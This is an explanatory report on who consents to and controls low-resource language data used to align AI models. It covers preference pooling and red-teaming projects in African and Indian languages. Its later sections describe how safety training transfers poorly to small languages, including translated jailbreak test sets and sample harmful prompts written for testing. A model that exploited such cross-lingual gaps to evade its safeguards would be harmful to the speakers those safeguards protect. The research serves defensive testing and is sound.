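# Community consent and control over low-resource language data used to align AI models

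## Alignment data, low-resource languages and who has a claim

AI developers use alignment data to shape or test how a trained model behaves. It includes fine-tuning data (example prompts with good answers, used to train the model further), preference data (records of which of two or more answers a person judged better) and red-teaming data (prompts written to draw harmful answers from a model, so that developers can measure and correct the fault). Developers can easily find people to write this data in English, but in a low-resource language, one with little digital text or speech to train on, they depend on a few speakers, who may belong to a community with firm views about who may use its language and for what.

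People in other fields had long debated what such a community can permit or refuse, and what it should get in return, before the question arose in AI. Indigenous Peoples assert a right to own, control, access and possess data that comes from them or concerns them. They call this Indigenous data sovereignty and have written standards for it, such as OCAP in Canada and the CARE Principles. They also demand free, prior and informed consent, meaning agreement that a people gives without pressure, before a project begins and with full knowledge of it. Linguists who record small languages have argued for decades over who may hear the recordings. Most of the documented disputes concern speech, dictionaries and translation, so their lessons apply to preference and red-teaming data only by analogy.

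### From collected text to a model that answers

A language model starts with pretraining. Developers gather text, mostly from the internet, clean it, and train the model to predict each next piece of text from what came before. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. The result is a base model, which mainly continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) shows the effect of later training by comparing how two models responded to the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model, completed it with George W. Bush, then continued with text about an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages, named Bush, gave the dates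 of his two terms and stopped.

Alignment data is used in those later stages. Oravi, a language invented for this example, has forty thousand speakers in a river valley, a radio station, a Bible translation and a few hundred web pages.

A fine-tuning example in Oravi might pair a request, such as "Write to my mother's elder sister and tell her I cannot come to the funeral", with the short letter a well-brought-up speaker would send. The developer trains the model to reproduce the letter using the same method as in pretraining, except that only the answer, not the request, counts towards the error. Lambert estimates that around a million prompts are enough for a strong general model. Oravi would need fewer, because models carry some ability over from one language to another, but even a few thousand would be a lot of work for the people who write the language well.

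For a preference judgement, an Oravi speaker chooses between two letters to an aunt, both written by the model. Both are grammatical, but one addresses the aunt with the pronoun that Oravi speakers keep for children and close friends, so the speaker picks the other. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. The training uses a formula that converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a person would choose one over the other. Developers then adjust the language model towards answers that score well.

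A nurse writes a red-teaming prompt in Oravi: "My baby has had a fever for three days. Which river plant will cure her so I can skip the clinic?" If the model names a plant, it has failed, and the developers know what to correct.

Developers increasingly have models write such material. According to Lambert, the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive asset, but synthetic data has largely replaced human-written data for fine-tuning because strong models now write better answers at scale than most people can. This argument depends on the model writing better than the person, which it probably doesn't in Oravi. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (Marivate, 2026) similarly argues that a model grading answers in a small language has the same gaps in its training as the model it grades, and that people with the linguistic and cultural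 competence to grade them are exceptionally scarce.

This gives the speakers some leverage. A developer can collect Oravi web pages for pretraining without anyone in the valley noticing, but the letter, the judgement and the fever prompt exist only if somebody makes them. The leverage is limited because a developer who gets no answer from the valley can machine-translate English alignment data instead. In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) describe machine translation as the usual first resort for safety data. They add that translation into many African languages is poor, which leaves undetected faults in place.

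### What "low-resource" measures

The most common definition of "low-resource" is the one above, having little digital text or speech regardless of the number of speakers, but researchers do not use the term consistently. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, searched the titles and abstracts of 80,314 papers on language technology and found the label, or a similar one, applied to 1,073 languages, which range from a few hundred to over a billion speakers. Researchers apply it to Basque as well as to Hawrami and Wixárika, which have far fewer digital resources.

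Massoud and Ahmadi's remedy is to score each of 8,168 languages from 0 to 100. The score combines counts of text corpora, models that include the language, benchmarks that test it, parallel translations, grammars and dictionaries. Nearly 74% of the languages score below 10, and more than half of those score zero. Only 2.4% score above 50. A developer who promises to cover "the world's languages" is therefore promising to work mostly on languages with almost no data to collect.

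Classifying languages by available data leaves out their speakers. In *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, Nigatu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 papers and found that the term "low-resource" covered four things: political and economic standing, people and devices, artifacts such as data and software, and the community's own agency over what gets built. Two languages can have similar amounts of data and differ on everything else. Cherokee and Kalaallisut, for example, are in the same data class. About 2,000 of the Cherokee Nation's 300,000 people speak Cherokee, which is endangered, while Kalaallisut has about 50,000 speakers and is the official language of Greenland. A developer who wants permission would have to approach the two communities quite differently, but would not learn this from the data class.

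Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster of five Māori iwi (tribes) in the far north of New Zealand, objects to the term "low resource". In slides for a talk to researchers, *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (2022), Mahelona asks them to write "under resourced" instead and calls it insulting to describe a language community as low resource while native speakers are alive. The linguist Steven Bird, whose work Massoud and Ahmadi discuss, also rejects wording that defines languages by what they lack, and proposes "local languages".

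If a language simply lacks data, anyone who collects some looks like a rescuer, but if it lacks investment, its speakers already hold something valuable and can reasonably set terms for its use. "Little data" often means little data that developers can reach. Te Hiku Media had digitised thousands of hours of archived Māori audio by 2017, according to National Indigenous Times' *Teaching the machines to speak*, and a count of public corpora would miss an archive that its owners keep private. "Low-resource" remains a usable term for the amount of text and speech developers can reach, but it is a poor guide to who has a claim on the language or how strong that claim is.

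### Three situations that people run together

Māori, Sámi and Lakota are the languages of Indigenous peoples with their own institutions. Māori have iwi, the Sámi elect parliaments in Norway, Sweden and Finland, and the Lakota have tribal governments that the United States recognises. Here the claim over language data belongs to a people as well as to the person who spoke or wrote it, and it rests on self-determination and on a history in which states suppressed the language. It can also have some legal footing. Mahelona recounts how the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the Crown, agreed in 1986 that the Māori language was a *taonga*, a treasure. The tribunal's recommendations generally do not bind the government, which carried these out only in part. Still, a developer who wants permission has institutions to ask, though there may be several (five iwi, three parliaments),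 and many members of the people may not speak the language. The Cherokee figures show how much the number of speakers can differ from the number of heirs. Both groups count as part of the speaker community, and they may want different things.

Tens of millions of people speak Hausa, mainly in Nigeria and Niger, yet all African languages together make up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, a large web corpus, according to Azime and colleagues. They rate Hausa "fully ready" for AI safety benchmarks on four grounds: available text, model performance, number of speakers and a national AI policy in a country where people speak it. They also ask local communities to take charge of collecting text, but it is hard to say who would do this for Hausa. No body could plausibly consent for all its speakers, and one that claimed to might only give a single faction a veto over everyone else's tools.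 Individuals have stronger claims, to pay, credit and privacy, as does the public through ordinary law. Someone who writes preference judgements in Hausa for a foreign company has a serious claim, but mainly as a worker.

The hardest case is a small or cross-border minority with no representative body. Hawrami is spoken on both sides of the border between Iran and Iraq, and no assembly represents all its speakers. Azime and colleagues list Tamasheq, a Tuareg language of the Sahara and the Sahel, among the languages spoken in countries with no national AI policy. Communities like these may have the same moral claim as the Sámi, and the same history of neglect or worse, but no office that can make the claim for them. A developer may be tempted to skip asking for consent because nobody can sign for the community, or to treat whoever answers an email as its representative. Both would be mistakes.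 Marivate warns of something close to the second in worldwide volunteer projects, which can over-sample emigrants and well-connected speakers at the expense of people in the country itself, who will live with the results.

A language can move between these situations or be in two at once. The Sámi also live in more than one country. But a rule written for one situation can do harm in another. Requiring tribal approval would stall work on Hausa without benefiting anyone. If only individual consent forms were required, a developer could bypass a Sámi parliament by hiring a few students.

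### One prompt, from the nurse to the phone

Suppose the Oravi nurse's fever prompt is eventually used in a product. *Amplify Initiative* (Rashid et al., 2025) describes a real project that gives a fair picture of the early steps. Google Research and Makerere University in Uganda worked with researchers in five African countries to collect red-teaming prompts from health workers, teachers, lawyers and other experts. The team chose sensitive subjects and trained the experts in workshops and on an Android app before unlocking the screen where they wrote and labelled their prompts.

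A contributor, such as a nurse, can refuse by not writing or by withdrawing what she wrote. The Amplify team trained 259 experts, and 155 of them are listed as co-authors of the 8,091 prompts. The rest may have declined or run out of time. A community body could refuse the whole project before contributors start writing, if such a body exists and someone consults it.

The collector, typically a university or a charity, can turn down the developer, insist on conditions or leave prompts out. A community can still withdraw material when the dataset is assembled. Nigatu and colleagues cite a speech project in Kanien'kéha, the Mohawk language, whose researchers had recorded 24 hours of audio. Community members told them it would be inappropriate to use the voices of speakers who had died. The researchers complied, and the finished corpus came to 3.46 hours. A prompt about fever contains no one's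 voice, so that reason would not apply to it, but whoever assembles the dataset could still show people the collection before it leaves and remove what they object to.

The next decision is where to host the dataset and who may download it. Te Hiku Media built its own platform because the big global ones require users to sign over certain rights, as NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports. The Amplify team published its dataset, which helps African researchers who need it but also means that a contributor's single act of consent covers use by people she will never meet.

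From this point, the developer alone decides whether to use the nurse's prompt to test a model, or to write a safe answer to it and train on the pair. Deleting the prompt from the dataset after training does not undo its effect on the model. The simplest remedy is to train again without it.

A path can also skip the speaker and the collector. OpenAI trained Whisper, its speech recognition model, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that this included 1,381 hours of Māori. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) criticised the release in Te Hiku's response, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*. In a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, they ask where the developers of such models got their Indigenous data, who gave them access, and who gave them the right to build something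 from it and release that openly. Each question concerns a different point on the path, and permission at one point does not imply permission at the next. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the user mmitchell later tried to refuse on Māori speakers' behalf. In *Māori language governance & removal*, mmitchell proposed working with Māori on how their data could be used, then retraining and re-releasing the model without it. A reply pointed out that the request was on the page of an English-only version.

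The company decides whether its final product will offer Oravi at all. Speakers can decline to use the product, but some won't be able to afford a device to run it. *Multilinguality at the Edge* (Miranda, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites figures that put the cost of a basic smartphone at up to 48% of a month's income for the poorest fifth of people in badly connected regions. The nurse's patients may be among them.

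### Two interests

Speakers want models that are useful and safe in their own language. On seven tasks that Azime and colleagues compiled, GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, averaged 81.0 in English but 67.0 across 14 African languages. Newer models have replaced it, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most experts agree that current systems still cannot perform equally well in languages with little digital presence. Safety does not automatically carry over from English either, because communities differ in what they consider allowable, as Miranda and colleagues note.

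Speakers also want a say in how others use their language. The Indigenous technology and culture experts in Chandran's report say that AI tools can help preserve and revive a language, but that taking the data without consent risks abuse and distorting the culture. Marivate, who works on African languages, describes colleagues who are torn between getting their languages into the leading models and representing their communities with integrity, and who are anxious about both.

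A community that keeps its recordings out of a pretraining corpus may keep its language out of the model, or at least make the model worse at it. But Oravi's few hundred web pages are probably in the corpus already, so if the valley refuses to supply fever prompts for alignment, the model will go on answering in Oravi, and it may go on naming plants. Some of the harm from withholding this correction would fall on parents in the valley who had no vote on the refusal. The developer cannot easily get the correction elsewhere, though, so if the speakers hand it over without terms, they give up most of their bargaining power.

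## Whose judgements preference and fine-tuning data record

When an Oravi speaker picks the letter with the respectful pronoun, her choice becomes one row in a dataset that may have hundreds of thousands. Whether it changes the model depends on the other rows and on what the developer decides before she sees the letters and after she chooses.

### From one choice to a trained model

The developer starts with a prompt, which may come from chat logs, from staff or from the rater. One or more models write two answers to it (sometimes more), and the rater picks the better one. The developer then trains the reward model, which Lambert describes as usually a language model with a small extra layer. Training adjusts its scores until they fit the raters' choices as well as possible, according to a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

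P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

A and B are answers to the same prompt, P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater chooses A, and r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers. Sigma (σ) is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The probability that a rater chooses A is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A's score is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it.

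In the last stage, the developer trains the language model towards high-scoring answers. The raters influence this stage only through their earlier choices, on which the scores are based.

The formula has a term for each answer but none for the rater. If two people disagree about the same pair of answers, their votes push the same two scores in opposite directions, and training settles on the difference between the scores that matches the overall share of votes.

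### What pooling does to a minority

Suppose that many comparisons set a formal answer, A, against a chatty one, B. Oravi speakers supply 5% of the comparisons and prefer A 90% of the time. The other raters prefer A 20% of the time. The pooled rate is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.235. The score difference that reproduces this rate is r_A − r_B = ln(0.235 / 0.765) ≈ −1.18, so the model learns to score B higher.

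With only the Oravi comparisons, the difference would be ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about +2.20. Without them, it would be about −1.39. The speakers' comparisons have therefore moved the difference by about a fifth of a point, without changing which answer scores higher. For the two answers to score equally, the speakers would have to supply about 43% of all comparisons, since 0.9 × 0.43 + 0.2 × 0.57 ≈ 0.5. The last stage of training can put them at a further disadvantage because it pushes the language model towards the higher-scoring answer. The finished model may hardly ever write A, even though A received almost a quarter of the votes.

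The reward model can tell from the prompt which language is being used, so it could learn to score Oravi answers differently from answers in other languages. That may well happen if only Oravi speakers rate Oravi prompts. But many speakers of small languages also use a larger one, and when they rate answers in the larger language, their votes go into the common pool. Oravi speakers are also outnumbered if the developer fills out the Oravi part of the dataset with judgements translated from English, because 95% of the "Oravi" comparisons then come from raters who don't know the language.

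People who contribute data usually have no control over the weights, the prompts, the candidate answers or the instructions to raters, so contributing data does not by itself give them a say.

A model learns the different kinds of answer in its fine-tuning data in roughly the proportions in which they appear, with no vote to choose between them. If 5% of the example letters follow Oravi manners, and nothing in the prompts distinguishes those letters, the model will write that way about 5% of the time. The subject of the examples matters too. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) searched Aya, a collection of examples that people wrote in 65 languages, for questions with some cultural content. They kept 457 of the 14,210 Arabic examples, and give "How many hearts does an octopus have?" as typical of those they discarded. Someone who answers that question in Arabic contributes good Arabic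 but very little judgement about matters such as how to treat an aunt.

### Who rates, and on what terms

The largest open multilingual preference dataset is Meta's Community Alignment. To build it, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*) collected 233,319 comparisons during 2025 from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. A data-labelling vendor hired the annotators and paid them between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. The annotators worked in English, French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi, none of which is a small language. Their instructions were to go by their own opinion and ignore what the company might value, which is more freedom than raters usually get.

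The "community" in the dataset's name is a set of individuals whom a vendor recruited to match population statistics. The vendor also required everyone to know some English, because the instructions were in English and its auditors read the annotators' explanations in English. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not represent places where people speak no English. Men made up 69% of the Indian annotators, and nearly three quarters were under 35. Of the 703 Brazilians, 0.3%, or two people, were Indigenous. An outside advisory group reviewed the plans, but in their account of recruitment Zhang and colleagues mention no body that represents a language community. They describe training, attention tests and pay there, but no consent procedure.

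NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on consent. It states that all annotators agreed, through the vendors, to the use of their data for training models. The vendors, Scale AI and Translated, also carried out the ethical review. Translated, which handled the multilingual part, commits to paying at least the local minimum wage. That part has 8,063 samples in 13 languages: Chinese, Korean, French, Spanish, Japanese, German, Russian, Portuguese, Italian, Vietnamese, Dutch, Polish and Indonesian. Here too, the description of recruitment does not mention approaching a community body. It is hard to think whom the team should have approached for Dutch or Korean. For Oravi, the same procedure would leave out the valley's institutions altogether, and the omission would be hard to repair because the licence allows anyone to reuse the data commercially.

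The team chose its languages by how often they appeared in a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared before April 2023. People who had no reason to use a chatbot, because it answered badly in their language, could not appear in that sample.

The instructions to raters also shape the data. Wang and colleagues told raters to rank answers by overall helpfulness, then correctness, then clarity, and to ignore small grammatical errors unless two answers were otherwise equal. An Oravi rater following these instructions could ignore the wrong pronoun as a small grammatical error. Raters also had to skip requests for medical advice, so they would have skipped the nurse's question about the feverish baby.

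Between three and five people rated each sample. The team kept the three ratings that agreed most and dropped the sample if even those lay far apart, reasoning that the task was probably too subjective or that a rater had missed something. This is a sensible way to catch careless work, but it also removes minority judgements. If five raters are drawn at random from the pool in the earlier example and every vote is equally strong, A wins only when at least three of them prefer it, which happens about 9% of the time. A's 23.5% support in the pool therefore becomes a win rate of about 9% in the data used to train the reward model. Marivate objects to treating disagreement as noise because it erases real variation in how people speak and what they find acceptable.

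### Too few raters

Marivate calls the underlying shortage the "Annotation Scarcity Paradox", meaning that developers can build and enlarge models much faster than anyone can find people to judge them. Counting raters understates the shortage, because a rater of open-ended answers has to notice false facts, unsafe suggestions and insults that only a local would recognise. Earlier tests of translation or word-labelling could rely on automatic scores. Of Africa's 2,144 languages, Marivate counts at least 150 with any speech recognition, 64 in a major benchmark and 20 that a regional language model supports. These figures cover tools and tests, and preference data is probably even scarcer.

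The shortage also affects widely spoken languages. For their own preference dataset, Guo and colleagues had two Arab, two Chinese and five Japanese annotators, plus a few people who checked a sample. The annotators agreed closely with the checkers. However, international students wrote the new questions on manners and everyday life, and agreement among so few raters is weak evidence of how people across the Arab world would judge the answers.

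Some remedies aim to use raters' time more efficiently. Marivate describes statistical methods for choosing the few test items that best separate good models from bad, so that raters can focus on those. These methods must first be calibrated with an initial set of human ratings, which the smallest languages do not have, and most developers use something cheaper instead.

### Translation, transfer and model judges

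One common method is to translate English preference data. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) used an OpenAI model to translate 3,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, an English dataset, into Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali. Wang and colleagues point out that the judgements in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4. The Swahili data therefore records GPT-4's judgements of English answers and no Swahili speaker's preferences.

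The results in *CARE* suggest that this loses something. Guo and colleagues trained several mid-sized models on judgements from native speakers and compared them with models trained on general preference data, much of it translated from English. The models trained on native judgements did better on cultural questions, although their training sets were 3 to 17 times smaller. Gemma2-9B, for example, rose from 5.33 to 5.84 out of ten on questions about Arab culture. But models that started out weak hardly improved, such as Mistral-7B, which went from 2.34 to 2.35 on Japanese culture. This is discouraging for Oravi, in which every model starts out weak, though the study covered only three large languages.

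A developer can also train the reward model on English judgements and apply it directly to other languages. *CroCo* (2026) used such a reward model to rank two language models' own answers, then trained each model on the rankings. The rankings were useful in most of the languages, and on open-ended writing the trained models beat the originals in 28 of 30 comparisons across 15 languages, some of them low-resource. However, *Relic* (2025) reports that reward models trained on high-resource languages are often unreliable in low-resource Indian languages, and proposes showing the reward model a few worked examples first.

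*GRPO Beyond English* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a related kind of training, reinforcement learning for reasoning. Much of the gain from training in one language carried over to others, and English was often not the best language to start from. But transfer was weaker for Swahili and Telugu, and data in those languages helped more.

A reward model trained in English and applied to Oravi ranks Oravi answers by the English raters' preferences, even if it transfers well. In the pooling example, this puts the community's share at zero and the difference at −1.39. Using the English raters' preferences does no harm where everyone wants the same thing, such as a correct sum or a readable paragraph. It fails on the pronoun, where preferences differ, and better transfer would only reproduce the English raters' choice more closely.

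Developers also use models as judges. *Konkani LLM* (2026), which covers a language of India's west coast, used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score answers for helpfulness, correct script and freedom from stray Marathi or Hindi. In *IndicTalk* (2026), a collection of conversations in nine Indian languages, a model rated the conversations, and two or three graduate students checked ten per language and script. The students' ratings broadly matched the model's, with both slightly higher for native scripts than for Latin letters.

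*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) compares ratings by native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam with ratings by two model judges, GPT-4o and the Indian model Sarvam-M. Both groups rated three models' answers to health questions. They ranked the three models in much the same order by average score, but barely agreed on individual answers. Each judge's ratings had a correlation of about 0.13 with the human ratings and about 0.40 with the other judge's, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. For helpfulness, Sarvam-M's correlation with the human ratings was indistinguishable from zero.

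Some of this gap is an artefact. The judges gave nearly everything close to full marks, which leaves little variation to correlate, and human ratings are noisy too. Both judges are now old, and newer ones may do better, but *The Invisible Gap* (2026) reports that automatic metrics still miss failures in Indian languages written in Latin letters. Its native-speaker raters scored every answer from scratch, but they had a reference score from Claude Opus 4.8, and such anchors tend to pull people's scores towards them.

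A developer can probably rely on a model judge to identify which of three models is worst in Kannada, but cannot rely on it to produce preference data, because each judgement becomes a training example and has to be individually correct.

### Separate reward models

The most direct alternative to pooling is for a developer to train one reward model on Oravi judgements alone, which would give the difference of +2.20, and use that model whenever somebody writes in Oravi. The nearest evidence that this can work comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tried to steer models towards particular values, such as traditional or secular ones. They used a model judge to simulate a group of raters who all held the value in question.

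Preference training on ordinary candidate answers mostly failed to steer a small Llama model towards traditional values. After training on answers from 21 different models, it beat its original version on those values only 56% of the time, where 50% is chance. In most cases, none of the four answers a model wrote was traditional, so raters could not choose one. When the researchers instead asked one model for four answers that "represent diverse values", the win rate rose to 81%.

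This means that an Oravi rater's own reward model is of little use to her if both letters get the pronoun wrong. Zhang and colleagues argue that models have learned about the less common values but don't express them by default. That is plausible for religious consolation in English, but much less so for kinship manners in Oravi, where somebody may have to write the good answer by hand.

Training separate models also requires deciding whom each one should represent. In a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, Zhang and colleagues found wide differences within each country, while the values they measured did not explain differences between countries on everyday prompts. A reward model for Brazil would still average over Brazilians, and one for Oravi would average the preferences of people in the valley, including teenagers, with those of emigrants. Whoever decides which raters count as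 Oravi has a good deal of power.

Outside data can sometimes help. Guo and colleagues found that adding questions about foreign cultures to the training improved a model's answers about the local culture, from 2.98 to 3.50 for Arabic. A community might do best to use other people's data for general competence and insist on its own judgements where manners and values differ. Nobody seems to have tested this combination in a language as small as Oravi.

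### Principles and tests that a community helps to write

By contrast, a written rule such as "Use the respectful pronoun for a parent's elder sister" applies however few people wrote it, provided the developer adopts it. Hamna and colleagues cite STELA, a framework whose researchers held discussion groups with underrepresented communities in the United States to draw up rules for chatbot behaviour. Unlike raters comparing pairs of responses, the participants could argue and change their minds before settling on a rule. The model must still interpret the rule correctly and apply it in the language concerned.

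Communities can also help write the test. Hamna and colleagues built theirs, Samiksha, with Microsoft Research India, Karya (an Indian organisation that pays people for data work) and the Collective Intelligence Project (a non-profit that wants the public to shape AI). They interviewed five civil-society organisations that work on health about what people want to know and what a good answer looks like. Fifteen native speakers then wrote 810 questions, at 10 rupees each. One asked whether papaya leaves help against dengue. Another, which a translated exam would be unlikely to include, asked what to do when the older women at home say to breastfeed at once and the hospital doctors prevent it.

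The community's influence is easier to see in the questions than in how the answers were rated. The researchers drew four criteria from the interviews: clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. These are close to the criteria Wang and colleagues gave their raters without consulting any civil-society group. In a second task, though, raters chose the better of two answers by personal preference, with no guidance on what "better" meant, and recorded a spoken explanation.

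The question writers were between 19 and 36, all but one had been to university, and all used chatbots regularly, so their views may not reflect those of the patients the organisations serve. As lay people, they could judge only whether an answer seemed accurate, which is a weak safeguard in medicine. The organisations received no payment for their time. They are experts on their communities but have no mandate to represent them, which may be acceptable for Hindi speakers but would not be for a people with its own parliament.

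The project has since grown to more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and six fields, with over 100,000 human evaluations, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*. Karya puts the number of questions at over 20,000. The organisers took a sample of the ratings back to experts and report that the experts and raters agreed, but give no figures. A group in Sri Lanka has run a small version of its own.

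The Collective Intelligence Project gives the example of a woman who asks, in a mixture of Hindi and English, how to stay safe from a violent husband without sending him to jail. A chatbot replies in English with the relevant section of a 2005 law. The reply is accurate and would pass most benchmarks. A helpline counsellor's version instead offers a confidential number where someone will speak her language.

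Anthropic has been working with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project on tests for agriculture and law, with Indian non-profits as the experts, and expects the results to inform how it improves later models. This gives the non-profits a kind of influence that they would not get from supplying 5% of the comparisons. But if a model does badly, a group that helped write the test can only publish the result, and the developer still decides whether to release the model in that language.

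## Red-teaming data in small languages

Developers who want a model to handle the Oravi nurse's fever question safely need similar questions to test and train the model. They have plenty in English but few in most other languages, where they rely on English safety training to carry over.

### The safety gap between languages

In safety training, a developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals or safer answers, and rewards it for handling new requests the same way. The model represents each request as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space, and training links some regions of that space to caution. If an Oravi request with the same meaning as a harmful English one falls outside those regions, the model may not treat it with caution. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports correlational evidence that prompts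 in low-resource languages connect only weakly to the regions shaped by English safety training, whether they are literal translations or contain local detail.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies, most of which attribute safety failures in these languages to pretraining. A model that has read little of a language represents it poorly, partly because it splits the words into many small fragments, and later safety training only partly fixes this. Other harms have no English counterpart, so there is no English safety training to transfer. The review cites tests in Hausa in which an open model from OpenAI described toxic local products as safe for people.

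*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent broad measurements. It tested models on the same situations in English and in ten African languages, including Hausa, Twi and Wolof. A model judge gave each answer two scores out of 100, one for how well it handled the risk and one for the quality of its language.

| Model | Risk handling, English | Risk handling, African languages | Language quality, English | Language quality, African languages |
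|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 99.0 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | 93.3 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 73.5 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 74.1 | 8.4 |

The safety gap in these ten languages has almost closed for the best commercial model, though the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, belongs to the same model family and may have favored it. The gap is still wide for small open models, the ones a clinic or local start-up can afford to run. All ten languages also have far more text than Oravi.

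The language scores matter because a model can fail to help with a harmful request by producing gibberish. Azime and colleagues call this "incidental non-assistance" and found a lot of it. A test that counts only whether the model helped would record the gibberish as safe behaviour, and that apparent safety could disappear once the model learned the language better. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), which covers Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, therefore measures comprehension failures separately from real refusals.

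Models are not always more vulnerable in low-resource languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed 1.9 million responses from 61 configurations of commercial models and found that 22 configurations were more vulnerable in English. However, its prompts came from MultiJail, a set translated from English, so it could not detect harms like the Hausa products. Developers' own assurances are not much help either. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) audited about twenty resources in Hausa, Swahili and French, and found that claims of multilingual coverage routinely proved unreliable when a single language was checked.

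### The Amplify Initiative pilot

The Amplify Initiative, on which the nurse's prompt is modeled, is the best-documented attempt to have local experts write this data. Its partners were Google Research, Makerere University's AI Lab, research leads at universities in Kenya and Malawi, a research lead at Hutzpa Innovations in Nigeria, and an independent researcher in Ghana. None of them was a body that represents a language community.

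The *Amplify Initiative* paper sets out seven steps:

1. The organisers form partnerships with local universities, research institutions and non-profits.
2. Together they pick sensitive domains, such as health or finance, divide them into topics, and recruit experts to match.
3. They settle on the kinds of harm to look for and on the social groups that the prompts may concern.
4. They teach the experts about generative AI, its likely harms in Africa and the writing of queries.
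5. The experts write and label the prompts, which the paper calls adversarial queries. The app rejects near-duplicates.
6. After a sprint of two to four weeks, the organisers debrief the experts and reward them.
7. Team members who know the region check each query for coherence, originality, local grounding and correct labels, then decide whether they need more.

The 155 authors drew on local beliefs and customs for many of their 8,091 queries. One query in Igbo asks whether hard work cures learning disabilities. Another, described in Google's announcement of the *Amplify Initiative*, concerns Ugandan women who eat a type of clay during pregnancy. Translating an English safety set would be unlikely to produce either query.

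About two thirds of the dataset (5,303 queries) is nevertheless in English. The rest is made up of 872 queries in Akan, 578 in Chichewa, 566 in Luganda, 338 in Igbo, 336 in Nigerian Pidgin and only 98 in Swahili. Many participants seemed more comfortable speaking than writing, and the team suggests recording audio in future.

The experts had little say over the categories. The organisers took the health topics from the World Health Organization and a United States biomedical centre, the labour topics from the International Labour Organization, and the education topics from two United Nations agencies. The five kinds of harm (hate speech, stereotypes, specialised advice, public-interest matters and misinformation) follow the usual policies for generative AI, with input from the local researchers. The experts wrote what they liked within these categories. The team admits that its topic list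 missed the role of traditional practices in how people look after their health, and the nurse's river plant falls under that missing topic.

Experts could request payment through the app. Rewards varied by country and included certificates and named authorship. The paper gives no pay rates and describes no consent form, ethics review or licence. Google's announcement calls the dataset open-source and says that, in the future, authors "may be able to track" how their contributions are used.

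Outsiders soon used the data. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) took some of the English queries and had GPT-5 write rules for answering each one. Two other models turned these into conversations that kept or broke the rules, and Google Translate translated the results into African languages, including Ewe, Xhosa and Zulu, in which none of the pilot's experts had written. The researchers thank Google's team for discussing the reuse with them, but mention no contact with the 155 experts. Their purpose was good, and they found a serious problem. Of the 15 models they tested for spotting violations, the most robust scored 98.4 in English and 80.6 when everything was in an African language. Still, a Ghanaian teacher who wrote a query in English had no way to decline its use in Ewe.

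Google has since enlarged the collection. *Amplifying Global Voices* (Rashid, Nakatumba-Nabende and colleagues, 2026) reports 10,044 queries from 213 experts in six countries, now including South Africa. Training Gemma, Google's open model, on these queries raised its accuracy from 32% to 75% at detecting culturally unsafe queries about the region. The gain shows how valuable the experts' work is to a developer, but Google and its research partners still control the project.

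### Other ways to make the data

Speakers of eight languages wrote the harmful prompts in Cohere's 2024 Aya red-teaming dataset, now mainly of historical interest, and labeled each harm as global or local. Later projects differ mostly in how much of the writing speakers do.

Verma, Ammah and colleagues (2026) worked with two African organisations to interview 410 people by phone in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa for *SAFARI*, a collection of stereotypes that developers can turn into tests. The interviewers spoke the participants' languages but often could not write them well, so they took notes in English, except in Swahili interviews, and professional linguists translated the English notes into the participants' languages.

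Azime and colleagues had Grok 3 invent the situations and write the prompts for AfriGuard, about 2,000 per language, and paid native speakers to check them. Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026) instead offered prizes on a data-science competition site. Competitors submitted 42,329 prompts, according to meganomaly (2026), in *Final Scores Are Live*. From these the organisers distilled 4,216 test items, as GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* reports. (GSMA is the mobile operators' trade body, which supported the contest.)

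| Dataset | Source of the content | Source of the text in African languages | Terms for contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplify pilot | 155 professionals | The same professionals | Payment or recognition; named authorship |
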